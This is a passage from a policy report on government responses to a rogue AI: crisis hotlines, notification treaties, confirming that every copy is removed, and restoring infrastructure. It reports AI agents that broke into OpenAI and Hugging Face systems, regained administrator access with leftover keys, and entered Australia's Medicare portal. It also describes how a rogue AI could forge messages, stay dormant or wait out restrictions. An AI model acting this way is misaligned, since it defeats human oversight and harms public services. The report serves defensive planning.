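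A government also can't warn others about an incident it hasn't heard about. American developers send most AI-specific details to the authorities voluntarily. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". The disputed Tencent case might have been easier to settle through technical staff than through public statements.

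The political scientist Christopher LaRoche considered an incident like the OpenAI break-ins in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. According to The Straits Times, he called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction", but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline can carry evidence that the other side can check, although it cannot make a denial believable. The list of infected machines would be useful to the victim even if it believed nothing else in the message.

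### The hotline, naval rules and nuclear notification

The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, so each side could translate messages carefully and keep a written record.

The hotline worked well on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. He asked Kosygin to inform the right people, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Johnson's explanation was easy to believe because the Soviet Union could watch the aircraft.

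The hotline was less useful when the leaders disagreed about the facts. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter did not believe him. A channel for cyber incidents, which the United States and Russia agreed on in 2013, had the same limitation. President Obama reportedly used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US election, but Russia denied interfering.

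The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with behaviour as well as messages. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required them to keep clear of one another, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons, and to signal their manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. Serious incidents became much rarer, partly because both navies wanted to protect their own crews and each could see when the other broke a rule. However, in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there, a question the agreement had not settled.

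Governments could adopt similar rules for AI agents. They could forbid agents, including those sent to remove a rogue system, from entering networks that control nuclear weapons. Responders could also cryptographically sign their software so that the other side could recognise it. But violations would be harder to detect than a warship on a collision course, and a signature would prove who sent the software without proving that it was harmless.

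The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the closest model for AI, because it requires a government to report its own country's failure. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. Under the convention, a state must immediately tell countries that might be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), about the nature, time and place of an accident. Each state names a contact point that is available at all hours, whereas the US and Chinese statements don't specify who would take the call.

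The convention's weakness is that a state must report an accident only if radiation crossing a border could matter for another country's safety, and the state where the accident happened judges this first. In autumn 2017, detectors across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals in Russia. No government reported an accident, and Russia denied that there had been one. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report. The convention also makes reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with the same exception would not require governments to report failures of military agents, which are the failures they would most want to hide.

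### Agreements drafted in advance

Governments adopted the 1986 convention only five months after Chernobyl. They could move so fast because the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines in 1985 on exchanging information after nuclear accidents. The disaster made governments willing to accept duties they had left voluntary.

Chatham House argues for drafting agreements on AI in advance. The nuclear example supports this, though a rogue AI might leave governments much less than five months. A draft could specify the form of the first warning, the contact points and how long companies must keep their logs. It could also include a host government's consent for foreign responders to delete copies of the AI from certain machines. Consent given in advance would make their entry lawful, so they would not have to plead necessity or prove that the host had broken the law.

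The draft does not have to be binding yet. Zilan Qian of the research group GovAI doubts that binding agreements on specific standards are likely soon and expects more progress from exchanges between researchers, according to Khaleej Times. At the UN Security Council in September, Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed adding systems for checking compliance and a global alert system later, Roytburg reports. A global alert system would help countries such as Australia, which a US–China channel leaves out, but governments need warnings about rogue agents sooner than they can verify everything else.

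The staff who would use an agreement also need practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Monthly exchanges about minor incidents would show each side how the other phrases its reports and how often its first accounts are wrong. An official who had received ten accurate reports would have some reason to believe the eleventh, although a government planning an attack could build trust in order to exploit it.

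### When the attack has reached the channel

A rogue AI could disable the channel between governments, read its messages or forge new ones. If it read a list of infected machines, it could abandon those machines before responders arrived. A forged message might be even more dangerous. The AI could clone the American president's voice and tell Xi that the United States had ordered the attack, and the real president's denial would then sound like a change of story.

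The designers of the 1963 hotline anticipated some of these problems. Each country encrypted its messages with single-use keys and delivered copies of the keys to the other through its embassy. The main cable had a radio backup. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so they soon noticed failures, such as when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable.

Governments could run a channel for AI incidents over separate satellite and cable links, using simple machines that send only text and never connect to the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Such a system would be harder for an AI agent to break into, but it would not protect a message that someone copied onto an infected office computer to show a minister.

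Backup routes help only if they don't fail together. If an attack had a 10% chance of disabling each of two independent links, it would have a 1% chance of disabling both. If both relied on the same power station, that chance could be close to 10%. An ambassador could walk to the foreign ministry with a printed message, which is slow but doesn't need either link. The two governments could agree that neither would take irreversible action based on an electronic message until the other's embassy had confirmed it in person.

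## Confirming that the system is gone and restoring services

Governments that have isolated data centres, blocked networks or grounded drones to stop a rogue AI will be under pressure to undo these measures quickly. Gruetzemacher writes that doing so while a copy survives "essentially resets the clock". Nobody has yet had to make this decision about an AI that had spread beyond its developer's reach, so the evidence comes from ordinary malware, the clean-ups of July 2026 and plans for cyberattacks by states.

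### When responders could call it finished

Before ending the response, officials would want to know that responders had accounted for every known copy of the agent, replaced every credential it could have stolen and rebuilt every machine it could have altered. They would also want to see no further activity from it.

OpenAI's first clean-up shows how easily responders can miss something. After agents took control of its internal software server, OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access, finishing by 8 July. The rebuilt server was clean but still offered services the agents could misuse. That same day, agents got back onto the internet by making the server send requests for them, and they set up their message board on it again. Eleven days later, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left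 behind.

Hugging Face was more thorough. It closed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The precaution makes sense because logs may record which credentials an intruder used but omit some that it only read. Hugging Face could not have declared the whole incident over by itself because, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents had also attacked another outside service.

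What counts as a copy of the agent depends on the model it ran on. If it ran on an open-weight model, many people have the same weights legitimately, so responders have to look for the agent's own instructions, notes, scaffolding and stolen keys. If it ran on leaked weights from a closed model, responders can search for the weights themselves, but the agent may have encrypted them or split them up.

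To rebuild a machine, responders need a copy of its software that the agent never touched. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) advises infrastructure operators to keep tested backups offline, including backups of firmware, the software built into the hardware. It also advises them to be ready to rebuild vital systems completely if they doubt that they have removed an intruder or can no longer trust their ordinary backups. Even the newest backup may be unsafe. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Any backup made in July or August could have included changes by the agent.

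When the NotPetya worm hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped almost all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled who could log in to its network. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had knocked it offline, which left Maersk with a clean copy to restore from. The company then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

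### How much silence proves

A lack of further activity is weak evidence that the system is gone, because a well-hidden copy would show none either. Suppose, for illustration, that responders have a 5% chance each day of noticing a surviving copy. The chance of missing it for 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and the chance of missing it for 60 days is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If officials initially think a copy is as likely as not to have survived, Bayes' rule puts the chance that one remains after 60 quiet days at 0.046 / (0.046 + 1), or about 4%. After 90 quiet days, it would be about 1%.

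This calculation assumes that the copy does something responders could notice. A dormant copy on a disk does not. The table shows how the result changes if there is some chance that a surviving copy is dormant and can't be found by monitoring:

| Chance that a surviving copy is dormant | Chance of survival after 30 quiet days | After 60 quiet days | However long the quiet lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
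| 0% | 18% | 4% | Approaches 0% |
| 20% | 27% | 19% | Never below 17% |
| 50% | 38% | 34% | Never below 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | Stays at 50% |

Containment can make silence less informative, because monitors see less when networks are down. If their daily chance of noticing an active copy fell from 5% to 1%, 60 quiet days would leave a 35% chance that a copy had survived, even if it could not go dormant. A copy like the one Gruetzemacher imagines, which waits for news that restrictions are easing, would also stay quiet for as long as officials kept the restrictions in place.

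Health officials face a similar problem with Ebola. The World Health Organization declares an outbreak over once 42 days have passed since the last patient recovered or was buried, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. Software has no such limit, since a file can sit on a disk for years and still run. The Ebola rule also has exceptions, such as a 2021 outbreak in Guinea that apparently began with a virus that had persisted in a survivor for at least five years.

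Waiting also does harm because restrictions stay in place. Suppose a relapse would do 1,000 units of harm and each day of restrictions does 5. Once the chance that an active copy survives has fallen to 10%, another day of waiting has a 0.5% chance of revealing it (10% × 5%). If finding it prevents the relapse, the extra day prevents 5 units of harm on average, as much as the restrictions cause. With the figures used above and no dormancy, officials would reach that point after about 43 quiet days.

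Waiting an extra day does not help if the surviving copy is dormant. Officials who fear this should search disks and restore services cautiously instead of waiting longer. They might also connect a few suspect machines to a sealed network, feed them false news that the emergency has ended, and see whether anything starts up. Nobody has tested this on a rogue AI, and a capable one might recognise the trick.

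### Reconnecting in stages

A single missed copy could undo weeks of work. If it doubled every 12 hours, the invented rate used earlier, and nobody interfered, there would be more than 1,000 copies in five days. Responders removing 80% a day would then need 31 days to get rid of them.

Electricity, water and communications would have to return early because almost everything else depends on them. They also depend on one another: engineers use telephones to coordinate the restart of power stations, and telephone exchanges run on batteries and generators until the power returns. Gruetzemacher lists governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as priorities for recovery.

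The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners advise operators to identify the systems that each critical service needs, and then the critical customers who depend on that service, such as military sites and lifeline services. Operators should set a target based on what those customers need, perhaps in megawatts or gallons of water a day. With these targets, a power company could supply a hospital before it had cleaned its billing system.

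Responders should probably restart large AI data centres late, since a surviving copy of the AI would need their chips. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting all systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, with specially designed versions for AI data centres. He also points out that responders can replace one restriction with another. If they had cut the electricity to stop an AI, they could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on, so that hospitals would have light and heating again while the AI remained contained.

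The Directorate also describes how a fictional electricity company could isolate its equipment in five steps. The company first stops staff connecting from home, then stops remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts the links between office and control networks, then the less important links between control networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. A company could reconnect by reversing these steps and watching for unusual traffic after each one.

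Equipment that has been offline for months will have missed security patches, so reconnecting it without them could expose it to the flaw the agent used. Staff would have to bring the patches in on USB sticks or other removable media. The Directorate warns that such media can carry malware, and that the machines used to scan them may be out of date.

Technicians also destroy evidence when they wipe a machine, so they should first copy its memory and disk. If a hospital can't wait for that, they should fit a new disk and store the old one. Investigators will need the agent's transcripts, time-stamped logs and altered files. They will also need a record of the responders' changes so that they don't mistake these for the agent's. A government may have to show this material to a rival to support its claim that it did not order the attack. The developer also needs it to replay the incident before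 restarting, as the US practices recommend. If responders keep the weights as evidence, they should store them offline under guard, because the weights are a surviving copy of the agent.

### If removal fails

Governments may never become confident that they have removed every copy. American officials faced a similar problem with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US infrastructure. The Record reports that when the campaign became public in 2023, officials said they aimed to root out all of the hackers. CISA was more pessimistic when it launched its CI Fortify programme on 5 May 2026. It told utilities to assume that, in a conflict, attackers will already have some access to the networks that control their equipment, according to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government*.

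CISA designed CI Fortify for attacks by hostile states, but a utility could use similar measures to operate while a rogue AI was still on the internet. It would disconnect its vital control systems from outside networks and continue to supply its customers. The US plans call for utilities to do this safely for "weeks to months", and Australia's target is three months. That might be long enough to repair other networks, but it would not be enough if the AI remained indefinitely.

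Ukraine has shown that people can run part of a power grid by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers and disabled some of the equipment used to control substations remotely. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on within about six hours. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working. Manual control requires switches that people can operate and enough staff who know how to use them. Keeping one worker at each of 200 substations around the clock would take about 840 people working 40 hours a week.

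Those workers would also need a separate communications system to receive instructions. The Directorate recommends dedicated fibre-optic lines where possible. Otherwise, it recommends strong encryption on a telephone company's lines, which operators should treat as potentially hostile. Encryption protects the contents of messages but doesn't keep the line working, so operators also need an emergency plan for an outage.

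An intruder in the office network should not be able to reach the pumps or circuit breakers. Many companies separate the office network from the vital one with software settings on shared equipment. The Directorate accepts this only as an interim measure, because an attacker who controls the equipment can change the settings. Physical separation requires the vital network to have its own switches, routers and computers. It should also have its own login and time services, since equipment can fail when it loses contact with them. Some sites could use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that a power station could send out readings without accepting commands.

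Gruetzemacher considers the more extreme solution of leaving some containment in place permanently. For example, a country might restore electricity but keep its networks disconnected. He thinks a rogue AI would probably stay quiet in these conditions and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. Replacing all network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

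In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) considers a less severe and perhaps more likely future. He argues that damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of life because failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody can foresee. He recommends building resilience at every level, from individuals and companies to local and national government, and draws on civil defence and the preparations for terrorism after 11 September 2001. He also argues that a country that handles such incidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, because it would keep more of AI's benefits. This gives governments a reason to prepare even if they think a rogue AI is unlikely.

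### What governments have built, and what it costs

By late 2026, governments mostly had guidance. The joint advice on isolation appeared on 28 July, and CISA's announcement (2026) called physical isolation the most risk-effective solution. CISA had also begun pilot assessments of infrastructure operators. However, POWER judged that utilities with cloud-connected control systems probably had significant work to do. Some might not be able to restart their software while isolated, because it must first contact a licensing server.

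CISA was still preparing its guidance on recovery on 21 September, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, a control systems expert at CISA, warned operators that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". CISA wants them to test the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only a few may not reveal how the systems depend on one another.

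Some exercises have tested recovery realistically. In November 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a week-long exercise on Plum Island, near New York, in which engineers restarted a dead power grid while a team of hackers attacked it. The exercise tested much of what a utility would need against a rogue AI, but the grid was small and the attackers were humans who stopped when the exercise ended.

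Plans for AI emergencies are less developed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) called for regular drills and formal plans with agreed triggers, and noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan sets out what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Local officials might have to act first. In RAND's games about a Chinese influence campaign, Smith and colleagues found that state and local authorities could face an attack without clear communication with federal agencies. CISA may also have less help to offer them, because it is rolling back services that support critical infrastructure (Alger, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*).

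Neither CISA's announcement nor the Australian guidance estimates the national cost of these preparations. A utility would have to buy separate network equipment, keep spare parts near where it would need them, and train staff for manual work they may never need to do. Some of the spending would pay for itself in storms and ordinary cyberattacks. It would also help against a rogue AI, because officials would be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they knew that hospitals and water supplies could keep running. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he finds that no state has acted on their work.
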